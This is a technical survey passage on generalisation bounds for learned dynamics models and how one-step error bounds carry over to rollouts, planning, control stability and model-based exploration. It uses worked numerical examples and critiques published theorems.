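Start two models with slightly different weights from the same state. Suppose that their next-state predictions from any given state differ by at most $\eta$, and that neither model stretches the distance between two states by more than a factor $\Lambda$ per step. The distance $e_k$ between the two runs after $k$ steps then satisfies

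$$e_{k+1} \le \Lambda e_k + \eta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_T \le \eta\,\frac{\Lambda^T-1}{\Lambda-1}.$$

The first term is the distance so far multiplied by $\Lambda$, and the second is the new disagreement at this step. With $\Lambda = 1.05$ and 200 steps, or ten seconds of the triple pendulum, the factor multiplying $\eta$ is about 346,000.

The continuous version is Grönwall's inequality. If two neural ODEs disagree about the rate of change by at most $\eta$, and that rate has Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ in the state, then the distance obeys $e(t) \le \eta t + \Lambda\int_0^t e(s)\,ds$. Grönwall's inequality turns this into

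$$e(t) \le \eta\, t\, e^{\Lambda t}.$$

This growth makes the covering number larger. To keep every network within a tolerance of some listed network at the end of the run, the grid of weights must be finer by the same factor. A grid that is $e^{\Lambda T}$ times finer in each of $p$ weights has $e^{p\Lambda T}$ times as many points, so the logarithm of the covering number gains $p\Lambda T$. If predictions cannot exceed a fixed size, so that the loss keeps its ceiling $C$, the gap is of order

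$$C\sqrt{\frac{p\,\big(\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\Lambda T\big)}{n}} ,$$

which grows only like the square root of the horizon.

The horizon has only a mild effect on the bound for the pendulum network with 860 weights. A tolerance of 0.1 after one step contributed about 17 per weight to the logarithm. If no network in the class stretches distances by more than 5 per cent a step, requiring the same tolerance after 200 steps adds about 13 per weight. The penalty at 150 trajectories, which was already vacuous, then rises by about a third, from about 56 to about 74.

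Published bounds are often much worse, for two reasons. First, if the model's output isn't clipped, the largest possible loss can grow like $e^{\Lambda T}$. Second, if the proof uses the same grid spacing for the weights however long the run, the amplification factor multiplies the bound instead of appearing inside a logarithm.

### Bounds with the exponential in front

Marion (2023), in *Generalization bounds for neural ordinary differential equations and deep residual networks*, studies models of the form

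$$\frac{dH_t}{dt} = \sum_{i=1}^m \theta_i(t)\,f_i(H_t), \qquad 0\le t\le 1,$$

where the functions $f_i$ are fixed and the $m$ parameter functions $\theta_i$ are learned. Each $f_i$ has Lipschitz constant $K$, and at any time the absolute values of the $\theta_i$ add up to at most $R$. The run always lasts one unit of time, so the horizon enters through $R$: ten seconds of running is the same as one second with parameters ten times as large.

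The proof first uses Grönwall's inequality to show that changing the parameters by a small amount moves the output by at most $2MKRe^{2KR}$ times that amount, where $M$ is the largest value of any $f_i$ on the inputs. It then covers the set of parameter functions. If the parameters are constant in time and the loss is the Euclidean distance, the gap is at most, with probability $1-\delta$,

$$B\sqrt{\frac{(m+1)\ln(Rmn)}{n}} + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad B = 6K e^{KR}\big(b_x + MR\,e^{KR} + b_y\big),$$

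where $b_x$ and $b_y$ limit the lengths of the inputs and targets. The bracket is the largest error the model could make, and it is exponential because nothing stops the state from growing. If the parameters vary with time, the bound gains a term that shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$.

At $KR = 10$, the factor $e^{KR}$ is about 22,000. It appears twice in $B$, and the product of the two is about 485 million.

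$KR$ reaches 10 quickly, even for a simple, stable system. The common neural ODE $dH_t/dt = W\sigma(H_t)$, where $\sigma$ is the activation function, has one parameter for each entry of the $d \times d$ matrix $W$, so $m = d^2$ and $R$ limits the sum of the entries' absolute values. If six variables each decay independently at a rate of one per second, this sum is 6, and $KR$ reaches 10 after 1.7 seconds. With 18 variables, as in the drone's state, it takes less than 0.6 seconds. The sum ignores signs, so decay adds to it just as growth does.

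For a full weight matrix the first term becomes $\sqrt2\,B\,(d+1)\sqrt{\ln(Rdn)/n}$. With the pendulum's six variables, states of length at most 4, 150 trajectories and $KR = 10$, this term is about 280 billion, while the loss is at most 8.

Marion proves a companion result for residual networks with $L$ layers, $H_{k+1} = H_k + \frac1L W_{k+1}\sigma(H_k)$, and $L$ does not appear in the bound. A dynamics model that predicts the change in the state, unrolled for $L$ steps, is such a network with the same matrix in every layer. Dividing a fixed time span into finer steps therefore does not loosen the bound, but the bound grows exponentially with the length of the span. If the matrices differ between layers, the bound also grows with the largest difference between neighbouring ones. In Marion's experiments on handwritten digits, with 1,000 layers of 30 units, the generalisation gap grew with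 that difference. Penalising the difference shrank the gap but did not improve the loss on test data.

Hanson and Raginsky (2024), in *Rademacher Complexity of Neural ODEs via Chen-Fliess Series*, avoid the covering number. They take the same kind of equation, with $m$ learned functions of time that never exceed $M$ in absolute value, and expand the final output as an infinite series. The term of order $k$ integrates a product of $k$ of the learned functions over ordered times $\tau_1 \le \dots \le \tau_k \le T$. Those times fill a region of volume $T^k/k!$, so each integral is at most $(MT)^k/k!$, and there are $m^k$ of them. The output is thus a weighted sum of fixed features of the starting state, like a very wide network with one layer, and bounding its Rademacher complexity is easy. When the fixed functions are linear, with matrices that stretch no vector by more than $a$, the series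 sums to

$$\hat R \le \frac{r}{\sqrt n}\; e^{\,mMTa},$$

where $r$ is the largest length of a starting state.

With $r = 4$, 150 runs and an exponent of 10, this is about 7,200 for a single output. That is far below Marion's figure, because the exponential occurs only once, but it is still too large to be useful. The exponent also contains $m$. If each of the 36 entries of a six-by-six matrix can be as large as one per second, the exponent reaches 10 in 0.28 seconds.

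A sharper proof cannot remove the exponential altogether, as a simple example shows. Let one variable follow $dx/dt = \theta x$ with a single constant parameter $\theta$ between $-a$ and $a$. After time $T$ the model has multiplied the starting state by a number between $e^{-aT}$ and $e^{aT}$. If all starting states have size $r$, the Rademacher complexity of this class is about $0.4\,(e^{aT}-e^{-aT})\,r/\sqrt n$. The class contains models whose predictions grow exponentially with $T$, and a guarantee for the whole class must cover them. Removing the exponential requires changing the class, by limiting either the outputs or the dynamics.

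### Limiting the outputs

*Upper Generalization Bounds for Neural Oscillators* (Huang, Zuev and colleagues, 2026) takes the first of these approaches. A neural oscillator is a second-order differential equation, $x'' = \Gamma(x, x', u)$, followed by an output network. Here $\Gamma$ is a small neural network and $u$ is an input that varies over time. Engineers use such models to predict how a structure responds to a changing load.

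Their estimate of how far the state moves when the weights change contains the factor $e^{2T(\Lambda+1)}$, as Grönwall's inequality would suggest. But they assume bounded outputs, and they let the weight grid get finer as the run gets longer, so the factor enters only through the logarithm of the covering number. For stable target systems and networks of width at most $w$, the main part of the penalty on the squared error, added up over the run, is of order

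$$\frac{T\,w^{2.5}\sqrt T}{\sqrt n}.$$

The largest possible value of that error also grows in proportion to $T$, so the penalty relative to this maximum grows like $\sqrt T$, as in the estimate above.

Polynomial growth is an improvement, but the bound is still large. With a width of 65 and the constants set to one, $w^{2.5}$ is about 34,000, and getting the bound under the ceiling takes more than a billion independent runs even at $T = 1$. The theory does seem to predict how the error scales. Huang and colleagues simulated a nonlinear structure under random earthquake loads, and the learned model's errors followed the predicted power laws in the number of samples and the duration. Limiting the size of the networks' weights also helped when data were scarce.

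### A 2025 bound for the wrong class of functions

Marion's theorem requires the rate of change to be linear in the parameters, which rules out networks with weights inside their nonlinearities. Verma and Kumar (2025) aim to remove this restriction in *Generalization Bound for a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*. They report a bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ on the generalisation gap for any rate of change that is Lipschitz in the state, even when the weights vary with time.

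They reason that a solution $z(t)$ of such an equation has a maximum speed, so it is a function of bounded variation, meaning that its total movement up and down is finite. They count how many functions of bounded variation on the time interval $[0, L]$ are distinguishable at a given tolerance, use the count in Dudley's integral, and put the resulting bound on the Rademacher complexity into the standard theorem.

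In this set-up, the predictor takes a starting state $x$ and returns the state at the end of the run, and the data are pairs of starting and final states. The standard theorem therefore requires a bound on the complexity of the maps from $x$ to the final state. The lemmas instead bound the complexity of the paths from $t$ to $z(t)$, which are functions of time rather than of the starting state.

Limiting how much each path varies over time does not limit the complexity of the class. Suppose that the models in a class can push each of the $n$ starting states up or down by a small amount, in every combination. Every path is then smooth and short, so it varies very little. But the class can match every pattern of random signs, so its complexity equals the size of the push and does not shrink as $1/\sqrt n$. With one state variable the argument could be repaired, because two solutions cannot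 cross and a higher starting state therefore always ends higher. States with two or more variables have no such order.

The theorem does not follow from its lemmas, so the bound is unreliable without a different proof. Even if the bound held, it would still depend on the horizon, because it contains the square root of a quantity that includes $e^{L\Lambda}$.

Verma and Kumar also report that the generalisation gap rose with the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics when they trained neural ODEs on two image datasets. This is weak support because they recorded both quantities at each epoch, and both could grow during training without one causing the other.

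### How stability removes the horizon

Go back to $e_{k+1} \le \Lambda e_k + \eta$ and suppose that the model shrinks distances, by a factor $\rho < 1$ at every step. The disagreements then add up to at most

$$e_T \le \eta\,(1+\rho+\rho^2+\dots) = \frac{\eta}{1-\rho}$$

however long the run. With $\rho = 0.95$ the factor is 20, against 346,000 after 200 steps at 1.05. The size of the state stays limited for the same reason, so both sources of the exponential disappear.

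Rácz, Petreczky and Daróczy (2024), in *Length independent generalization bounds for deep SSM architectures*, prove this for deep state-space models. Their model consists of an encoder, a stack of blocks, an average over time and a decoder. Each block applies a stable linear recurrence and then a nonlinear function, and may add a multiple $\alpha$ of its input to its output. The recurrence is stable if every eigenvalue of its state matrix $A$ has absolute value below 1.

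Their measure of a linear recurrence is its system norm, the largest factor by which it can amplify an entire input signal. Control engineers have used such norms for decades. If $A$ stretches no vector by more than $\rho < 1$, the largest output at any moment is at most

$$\|D\| + \frac{\|B\|\,\|C\|}{1-\rho}$$

times the largest input, whatever the length of the signal. A second norm, which compares the largest output with the total energy of the input, grows more slowly, like $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$.

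To combine the blocks they define a Rademacher contraction. Take $n$ signals, give each a random sign and average them. A class of functions is a $(\mu, c)$-contraction if applying any of its members to the signals first makes the expected size of that average at most $\mu$ times as large, plus $c/\sqrt n$. A linear recurrence qualifies with $c = 0$ and $\mu$ equal to its system norm, because a linear map can be moved outside the signed average. The composition lemma then handles the stack. A $(\mu_1, c_1)$-contraction followed by a $(\mu_2, c_2)$-contraction is a

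$$(\mu_1\mu_2,\; \mu_2c_1 + c_2)\text{-contraction},$$

as one sees by applying the definition to the second and then to the first. For the whole model the gap is of order $(\mu K_u + c)/\sqrt n$, where $K_u$ limits the size of the input signal and

$$\mu \le K_{\text{enc}}K_{\text{dec}}\prod_{i}\big(\mu_{g_i}K + \alpha_i\big).$$

$K$ is the largest system norm, $\mu_{g_i}$ is the contraction factor of the nonlinear function in block $i$, and $K_{\text{enc}}$ and $K_{\text{dec}}$ limit the encoder and decoder weights. The number of time steps does not appear in the bound.

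The bound grows with depth because the product has one factor per block. A single slow recurrence with $\rho = 0.95$, $B = C = 1$ and $D = 0$ has a system norm of 20. If the nonlinear functions do not amplify and $\alpha = 1$, each block contributes a factor of 21, and four blocks contribute about 194,000. With system norms of 0.5, four blocks would contribute only about 5, but recurrences that weak carry little information forward.

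The bound is exactly "length independent" only when the total energy of the input stays fixed, because $K_u$ limits the square root of the summed squares of the whole input sequence. If the input at each step has a fixed typical size, this root grows like the square root of the length, so a recording 100 times as long gives a bound ten times as large. As Huang and colleagues point out, the theorem also covers only models that return one number for a whole sequence, while a dynamics model must return a full state at many steps.

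### A recurrent network trained on one recording

Eringis, Leth and colleagues (2023), in *PAC-Bayes Generalisation Bounds for Dynamical Systems Including Stable RNNs*, derive a bound that needs only a single recording. Unlike the bounds in six earlier analyses of recurrent networks that they list, it does not grow with the number of time steps. It is a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the average loss over a distribution of networks and becomes looser the further that distribution is from one fixed in advance.

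The expected loss here is the error of the next prediction after the network has run for a very long time on true measurements. Both the network and the system that generated the data must be strongly stable, meaning that each has a single steady path for any bounded input, and the distance to it from any starting state shrinks at least as fast as a constant times $\rho^t$. The effect of a disturbance in the input must fade in the same way. For a recurrent network with ReLU or tanh units, it is enough that the matrix acting on the hidden state shortens every nonzero vector.

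In the bound, the starting state and the memory of the network contribute terms in $1/(1-\rho)$ and $1/(1-\rho)^2$, which come from adding up the fading effects of all past inputs. Once $\rho$ is close to 1 the squared term dominates. If the loss has a fixed Lipschitz constant, the penalty for a recording of $T$ steps is then roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(1-\rho)^2\,\sqrt T}.$$

Moving $\rho$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the penalty by 100, and making up for that takes 10,000 times as much data. The blocking argument for one-step models would require about a tenfold increase. This bound does not depend on the horizon, but it is very sensitive to how slowly the influence of past states fades, and it goes to infinity as $\rho$ approaches 1.

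Stacking layers pushes the estimate of $\rho$ closer to 1. Eringis and colleagues calculate that the combined rate of two systems in series is the square root of the larger of the two rates. If each layer has a rate of 0.9, the combined rate is 0.949 for two layers, 0.974 for three and 0.987 for four. Each extra layer roughly doubles $1/(1-\rho)$. They leave open whether this is an artefact of the method or a real tendency of deeper networks to overfit.

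Their numerical example is a simulated system with two hidden states, one input and one output, and the predictors are recurrent networks of the same shape. The bound on the squared error is below 1 with 9 or more data points, which looks remarkable next to the figures above. They take 1 as the threshold because always predicting zero never gives a squared error above 1.

Always predicting zero gives a loss well below 1. With the printed coefficients, the output is the tanh of $-0.53$ plus small fluctuating terms, so it stays near $-0.49$. By a rough estimate, always predicting zero has an expected loss of about 0.23, and always predicting $-0.49$ has a loss below 0.01. A guarantee just under 1 is therefore about four times the loss of a model that has learned nothing. When the outputs vary this little, a bound can be non-vacuous without showing that the model has learned anything.

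Disturbances also die out quickly in this example, which is the property that matters most for this bound. The system's own matrix shrinks distances to 0.57 of their size at every step, so less than 1 per cent of a disturbance is left after nine steps. The distribution fixed in advance gives the networks weights of about 0.14, which puts their typical contraction rate near 0.25. Eringis and colleagues also knew the constants that describe the data, since they had built the generator. An engineer with a real machine would have to find those constants some other way, and errors in them would make the bound unreliable.

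### Machines that do not forget

The stability condition requires that two copies of a system, given the same inputs, approach each other from any two starting states. A motor with friction, or a robot arm under a good stabilising controller, may well satisfy it, but many systems do not.

Position is the simplest case. Two drones that start one metre apart and receive the same motor forces stay one metre apart in still air, so $\rho$ is exactly 1 and the bounds are infinite. Engineers can often avoid this by leaving position out of the model's memory and adding up the predicted velocities afterwards. A frictionless pendulum is harder to fix because it keeps its energy, so a high swing and a low swing never merge. A legged robot also has no single steady path if it can be either standing or lying on its back under the same motor commands.

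Chaotic systems, such as a triple pendulum swinging high, violate the condition most severely, because by definition nearby starting states separate exponentially. Their amplification factor of more than 1 per step comes from the physics, so any accurate model must share it.

An engineer could still fit a stable model to such a system. The theorem of Rácz and colleagues would apply, since it restricts only the model and not the source of the data. But the effect of a stable model's initial state fades, so after a long enough run without new measurements, the model would predict almost the same state for every start. Both the training loss and the expected loss would then be large, even though the gap between them would be small.

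For a chaotic system, a bound can still rely on the outputs being bounded, but it then carries a penalty that grows like the square root of the horizon. The alternative is to give the network the measured state at every step. The network then doesn't need to remember the initial state, and it can be stable in the required sense even when the system it models is not. Once the model has to run on its own predictions, small differences between states grow again.

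## Does a bound on one-step error protect rollouts, planning and control?

A bound on one-step error does not protect rollouts, planning or control on its own. The bounds in the earlier sections limit a model's average error over the states in the recording. But a rollout accumulates errors, a planner favours action sequences whose outcomes the model overestimates, and a proof that a controller is stable needs a limit on the largest error in a whole region. Theorems extend one-step bounds to each of these cases, but the resulting guarantees are usually very weak even when the one-step error is small.

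### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma is a standard result on this question in reinforcement learning theory. In its setting, a fixed policy collects a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and a reward $t$ steps ahead is weighted by $\gamma^t$, where the discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The value of a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state on, which is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

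Let $P$ hold the true probabilities of moving from state to state under the policy, and $\hat P$ the model's. Suppose that at every state the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, and that the model has the rewards right. The value today is the reward plus the discounted value tomorrow, so $V = R + \gamma PV$ and $\hat V = R + \gamma \hat P\hat V$. Subtracting gives

$$V - \hat V = \gamma(P-\hat P)V + \gamma\hat P(V-\hat V).$$

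In the first term, the model moves at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability between states whose values differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The second term is at most $\gamma$ times the largest value error anywhere. If $\Delta$ is that largest error, then $\Delta \le \gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma) + \gamma\Delta$, and so

$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 99, while the largest possible value is 100. The guarantee is therefore almost vacuous even for a model that gets every transition right to within one per cent.

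About half of that figure is waste, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show. The recursion charges a fresh $\varepsilon$ at every step, so after 100 steps it has misplaced all of the probability, and after 200 steps twice as much as there is. They instead track how far the two state distributions still overlap. At least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the overlap survives each step, so at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$ is left after $t$ steps. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

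$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)},$$

which is about 50 for the same numbers.

Nobody can improve on this formula without further assumptions, because a two-state system attains it exactly. The real system never leaves the state it starts in, and one state gives a reward of 1 at every step while the other gives none. The model is the same except that it moves from the rewarding state to the other with probability 0.01 per step. Discounting by 0.99 has the same effect as a 1 per cent chance at each step that the rewards stop. The model adds a second chance of about the same size, so its value for the rewarding state is about half the true one.

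A planner can lose up to twice as much, because it picks the policy that is best in the model, and the model may undervalue the truly best policy while overvaluing the one the planner picks. Lobel and Parr's argument then allows a loss of 99.5 out of 100.

A total variation error of 0.01 at every state is also hard to reach. If the true system and the model are both deterministic and their predictions differ even slightly, the total variation between them is 1, the maximum. The lemma is therefore vacuous for the noiseless triple pendulum unless the model is perfect. If both have the same Gaussian noise, an error of 0.01 means that the model's mean prediction is off by only 2.5 per cent of the noise level. The most favourable estimate for a single trajectory, with 860 weights and 100,000 steps, was about 9 per cent of the noise level. Even if that held at every state and not only on average,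 the value error could be as large as 79.

### Measuring the error as a distance

For a physical machine it is more natural to ask how far the predicted state is from the true one. Let $x_k$ be the true state after $k$ steps and $\hat x_k$ the state in the rollout, both under the same actions, and let $e_k$ be the distance between them. With $f$ for the true dynamics and $h$ for the model,

$$e_{k+1} \le \lVert h(\hat x_k) - h(x_k)\rVert + \lVert h(x_k) - f(x_k)\rVert \le \Lambda e_k + \eta,$$

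where $\Lambda$ is the model's Lipschitz constant and $\eta$ its largest one-step error on the true trajectory. This is the recursion from the previous section, with the real system in place of the second model, so again $e_K \le \eta\,(\Lambda^K-1)/(\Lambda-1)$.

One could also compare $h$ and $f$ at the predicted state, but that version uses the Lipschitz constant of the real system, which nobody knows exactly, and it needs the model to be accurate at states the real system may never reach. The version above needs accuracy only at states the real system visits, and it uses the model's Lipschitz constant, which an engineer can bound from the model's weights.

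Suppose the pendulum network's error is at most 0.027 at every step, which is optimistic because 0.027 was its average error. The loss cannot exceed 8, but with $\Lambda = 1.1$ the bound passes 8 at step 36, after 1.8 seconds of simulated time, and reaches about 31 at step 50.

This worst case can occur. If the true system multiplies a single number by 1.1 at each step, and the model does the same but always adds 0.027, the rollout error equals the bound. Reaching the bound requires a system that stretches in the same direction at every step and a model whose error always points in that direction. If the errors are independent across steps and average zero, the typical distance after 50 steps is about 7 instead of 31. At $\Lambda = 1$ it is 0.19, against a bound of 1.35. Such errors make the distance smaller, but it still grows exponentially when the system stretches distances.

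### How far ahead a model can be reliable

The Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ bounds how much one step can amplify an error in the worst direction at the worst state. A Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ describes average growth in a particular direction, where a small error grows by a factor of about $e^{\lambda}$ per step over a long run. The exponent can never exceed $\ln\Lambda$ and is often much smaller.

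*Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) uses the exponents to calculate how long predictions stay within a tolerance. In expanding directions, where $\lambda$ is positive, the reliable horizon grows like $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\lambda$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of the error being amplified as a fraction of the tolerance, so a stricter tolerance shortens the horizon. Where $\lambda$ is zero, the error grows in proportion to time, and in contracting directions it levels off at a fixed value above zero. The theorem applies to models built to respect a symmetry. It limits how much the rollout error can differ between a situation and its symmetric copies, such as the same scene rotated, but not the total error. However, its sum over time is the geometric sum of the distance bound, with $e^\lambda$ in place of $\Lambda$, so the distance bound also gives a logarithmic horizon.

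When errors grow geometrically, the number of steps over which a planner can rely on a model grows only logarithmically as one-step error falls. If errors grow by a factor of 1.1 per step, cutting the one-step error to a tenth keeps the model reliable for about 24 more steps, or 1.2 seconds on the pendulum. At the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$, that reduction takes 100 times as much data.

An engineer can read the exponents off the trained model if the model has them right. Wang tested this on Lorenz-96, a simulated chaotic system with 40 variables. A network that shared the system's symmetry closely recovered all 40 exponents. An ordinary network trained on the same data did not, and overestimated the largest by a factor of about 3.4. Wang then gave a forecaster a fixed number of new measurements and used each network's exponents to decide when to take them. In the median run, the forecaster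 exceeded its error tolerance 10 per cent of the time with the symmetric network's exponents and 63 per cent of the time with the ordinary network's. The inflated exponents made the forecaster take measurements too often and run out.

### The planner chooses where the model is used

Both the simulation lemma and the distance bound need a limit on the error at every state that matters, not an average over the recording. The simplest repair is to bound the density ratio: if no state and action occurs more than $\kappa$ times as often under the planner as in the recording, the planner's average error is at most $\kappa$ times the recorded one. If a region makes up 0.1 per cent of the recording and the planner spends half its time there, $\kappa$ is at least 500. A recorded average error of 0.027 then gives a bound of at least 13.5 for the planner, which is above the pendulum's ceiling of 8.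 If the region is absent from the recording, $\kappa$ is infinite.

A planner also tends to choose action sequences whose returns the model overestimates. Suppose it compares 1,000 equally good sequences, and the model's errors in predicting their returns are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The model will overestimate the return of the sequence that looks best by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. The model was already selected in a similar way during training, for its low error on a finite sample.

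One defence is to plan pessimistically, by choosing the policy whose worst return is highest among all models that fit the recording nearly as well as the best-fitting one. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, bound the loss of such a policy relative to any policy one cares to compare it with. Their bound is

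$$\frac{\sqrt{C}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{4\epsilon + c\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\Phi|/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{\ln(2|\Phi|/\delta)}{N}\right)},$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded transitions, $\Phi$ the set of models that fit well enough, $\epsilon$ the tolerance that defines "well enough" and $c$ a constant. The concentrability coefficient $C$ does the work of the density ratio. It compares a model's squared error on the states that the comparison policy visits with its squared error on the recording, and takes the worst ratio over all models. The recording therefore has to cover the places where a good policy goes, but not everywhere the planner might be tempted to go.

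The bound still needs a very large dataset to be informative. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the leading factor is 10,000, so the square root must be below 0.01 for the bound to fall below the largest possible value. Even with perfect coverage, $c = 1$, $\epsilon = 0$ and a single model in the set, this takes about 370 million transitions. If the set instead contains every network with 860 32-bit weights, it takes about 1.9 trillion.

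The tolerance $\epsilon$ must also be large enough for the set to contain the true system. For the usual neural models, which predict a Gaussian distribution over next states, Chen and colleagues give a sufficient $\epsilon$ of order $d^2$ times the number of distinct recorded state-action pairs, divided by $N$, up to a logarithm, provided the recording contains many transitions from each pair. A machine with continuous states practically never returns to exactly the same state, so the number of distinct pairs equals $N$ and this $\epsilon$ does not shrink as the recording grows.

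### Familiar parts in new combinations

Another response is to replace a pessimistic bound on model error with the error measured under new behaviour, as Janner and colleagues did in 2019 with model-based policy optimisation (MBPO). The measurement is an estimate and guarantees nothing about the next policy, but it can be far smaller than the bound.

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) measures how much the error can rise. It takes four simulated tasks that researchers commonly use to test world models and adds eight variants with new goals. In one original task, for example, the agent pushes a block to a target position, and in the variant it has to move around the block. Every position and action in the variants lies within the range of the training data, but the combinations are rare.

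Some of the models received the true state as input, so poor image processing could not explain their failures. When the agent moved through free space, these models' errors rose far less than in tasks with contact, and sometimes did not rise at all. In the variants with object contact, the squared rollout error was often ten to a thousand times as large as on the original task, so the error measured as a distance grew by a factor of roughly 3 to 30. Planning success fell in all the contact variants.

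The recordings came from experts pursuing a goal, which suggests how a model can have a low one-step error and still be useless for planning. If the expert always moves towards the block, the state alone almost determines the next state, so a model can fit the recording while ignoring the action. Its expected loss on the recorded distribution would be small, and so would a tight generalisation bound, but the model would predict the same outcome for every action a planner tried. Nam and colleagues found signs of this. When they swapped in other actions at a fixed state, the models' predictions changed least in the regions where the expert's behaviour was most uniform.

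Lower rollout error does not always mean better plans. In a variant of a two-room navigation task, rollout error fell for every type of model, yet the models that worked from images planned worse, apparently because their learned representations distorted the distances that the planner used.

### What a stability proof needs

A drone close to the ground flies through air it has disturbed, which textbook mechanics describes badly. In *Neural Lander*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) used 350 seconds of flight data to train a network to predict the extra force, and built a controller that subtracts the prediction. Their controller reduced the height error on landing from 13 centimetres with a standard controller to zero, and in flights across a table from 15.3 to 2.7 centimetres.

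They also proved the controller stable. Part of the proof depends on the network's Lipschitz constant, which they controlled by spectral normalisation. During training they divided each weight matrix by its spectral norm and multiplied it by a fixed number, so that the product of the spectral norms over all layers equalled a chosen constant $L$. The extra force depends on the motor commands, and the commands depend on the predicted force, so the controller solves for both by repeated substitution. This converges if $L$ is small enough, because each substitution then shrinks the remaining error.

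The other part is the prediction error. Whatever force the network gets wrong acts on the drone as a disturbance. The position error ends up no larger than

$$\frac{\epsilon_m}{c\,(k - L\rho)},$$

where $c$ and $k$ are feedback gains, $\rho$ limits how fast the motor commands change, and $\epsilon_m$ is the largest error of the network anywhere in the region of states and commands the drone might use. Shi and colleagues assume that $\epsilon_m$ is finite and known. In support they cite evidence that networks generalise well to data similar to their training data, but that evidence concerns average error.

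The proof cannot use the average error instead. A steady force error pushes the drone until the feedback balances it, and the drone then stays there. If the network has a large error at that state, the error persists for as long as the drone stays there, however rare the state was in the recording.

Spectral normalisation limits how fast the network's output can change, but with many inputs a small average error still says little about the maximum error. Suppose the true force is smooth too, so that the error has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the recording evenly covers a box of inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1. An error of 0.5 at the centre must then shrink gradually over a ball of radius 0.5. With six inputs, such a spike can add as little as about 0.006 to the average error. With 18, it can add less than one hundred-millionth, which no realistic measurement of the average would detect.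 To exclude an error of 0.1 at the centre with six inputs, the average would have to be below about $7 \times 10^{-8}$.

### Exploring until the model is right

An agent that can act in the real system can plan with its model, see where the plan fails and correct the model there, so it does not need recorded data that covers everything in advance. Theorists measure its performance by regret, the total reward it loses while learning compared with the best policy.

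In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression* (Ayoub, Jia and colleagues, 2020), the agent keeps a set of all models consistent with its data so far. Before each episode it picks the model in the set with the highest predicted return and follows the best policy for that model. If that prediction proves too high during the episode, the agent drops the model. Models count as consistent if they predict the values of next states well, so the agent need not model details that do not affect reward.

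The regret depends on how often the agent can meet an input whose outcome its earlier data don't predict, which the eluder dimension measures. An input is independent of earlier inputs if two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier ones but differ noticeably on the new one. The eluder dimension $d_E$ is the length of the longest sequence in which each input is independent of those before it. For linear functions it is about the number of parameters, because the values at that many well-chosen inputs determine the function.

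With $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and a log-covering number of $\ln N$, the main term of the bound on total regret is

$$4\sqrt{2}\;H\sqrt{d_E\,\ln N\;KH}.$$

The bound contains neither the number of states nor the number of actions. Because the agent cannot lose more than $H$ per episode, the bound is informative only once the number of episodes $K$ exceeds about $32\,H\,d_E\ln N$. For the 65-unit pendulum network, $\ln N$ was about 14,000. Even if the network's eluder dimension were as low as 860, its number of weights, and episodes lasted 50 steps, the threshold would be 19 billion episodes. For a model that is a weighted mixture of 36 known models, the corresponding figure is about 65,000 episodes, with constants left out.

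The theorem also assumes that the class contains the true system. In *Model Selection for Generic Reinforcement Learning*, Ghosh, Chowdhury and Ramachandran (2021) let the agent start from a nested series of classes and find the smallest one that contains the true system. This adds regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The method does online roughly what Stamouli and colleagues did with their eight pendulum networks, but the classes must be clearly separated and one of them must still contain the true system. Ayoub and colleagues also call the optimistic choice of model computationally intractable in general, and they ran their own experiments on small systems with finitely many states.

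### One ReLU unit is enough to defeat exploration

For neural networks, the eluder dimension is much larger than the number of weights. *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Yang and Ma, 2021) proves that the eluder dimension of one-layer networks with $d$ inputs is at least of order $(1/\varepsilon)^{d-1}$ at scale $\varepsilon$. With constants set to one and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this lower bound is 100,000 for six inputs and $10^{17}$ for 18.

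The example is a single ReLU unit. The agent picks a unit vector $a$ and receives the reward $\max(\theta\cdot a - 0.9,\, 0)$, where $\theta$ is an unknown unit vector. The reward is zero unless $a$ is within about 26° of $\theta$. In six dimensions about one direction in 350 gives a nonzero reward, and in 18 dimensions about one in 13 million. Each failed attempt rules out only a tiny share of the possible $\theta$, so the agent has to search nearly the whole sphere. This holds for every algorithm that looks for the best action, whether or not it is optimistic.

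The same class is easy to learn in the sense of the earlier sections, because a single ReLU unit with weights of bounded norm has a Rademacher complexity that does not depend on the dimension. On random directions, a model that always predicts zero is nearly perfect on average, so a generalisation bound that gives a tiny error would be correct, even though the error is concentrated in the one place the agent is trying to find.

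Optimistic exploration can fail even when the true reward is linear. Dong and colleagues consider an agent that models such a reward with two-layer networks. The agent keeps predicting extra reward in some untested direction, and needs exponentially many attempts to rule this out in every direction.

The ViOlin algorithm looks for a policy that no small change would improve noticeably, rather than for the best policy overall. It alternates between following the model's best policy and refitting the model. The refitted model must also get the slope and curvature of the return right, since these indicate which small changes help. After $T$ rounds, the regret against such a local optimum is of order $\sqrt{T\,\mathfrak R_T}/\varepsilon^2$. Here $\mathfrak R_T$ is the sequential Rademacher complexity, a version of Rademacher complexity in which each input may depend on the earlier random signs.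 This dependence is needed because the agent's earlier actions affect the data. For two-layer networks in the single-action setting, the regret grows like $T^{3/4}/\varepsilon^2$ and does not depend on the number of action variables.

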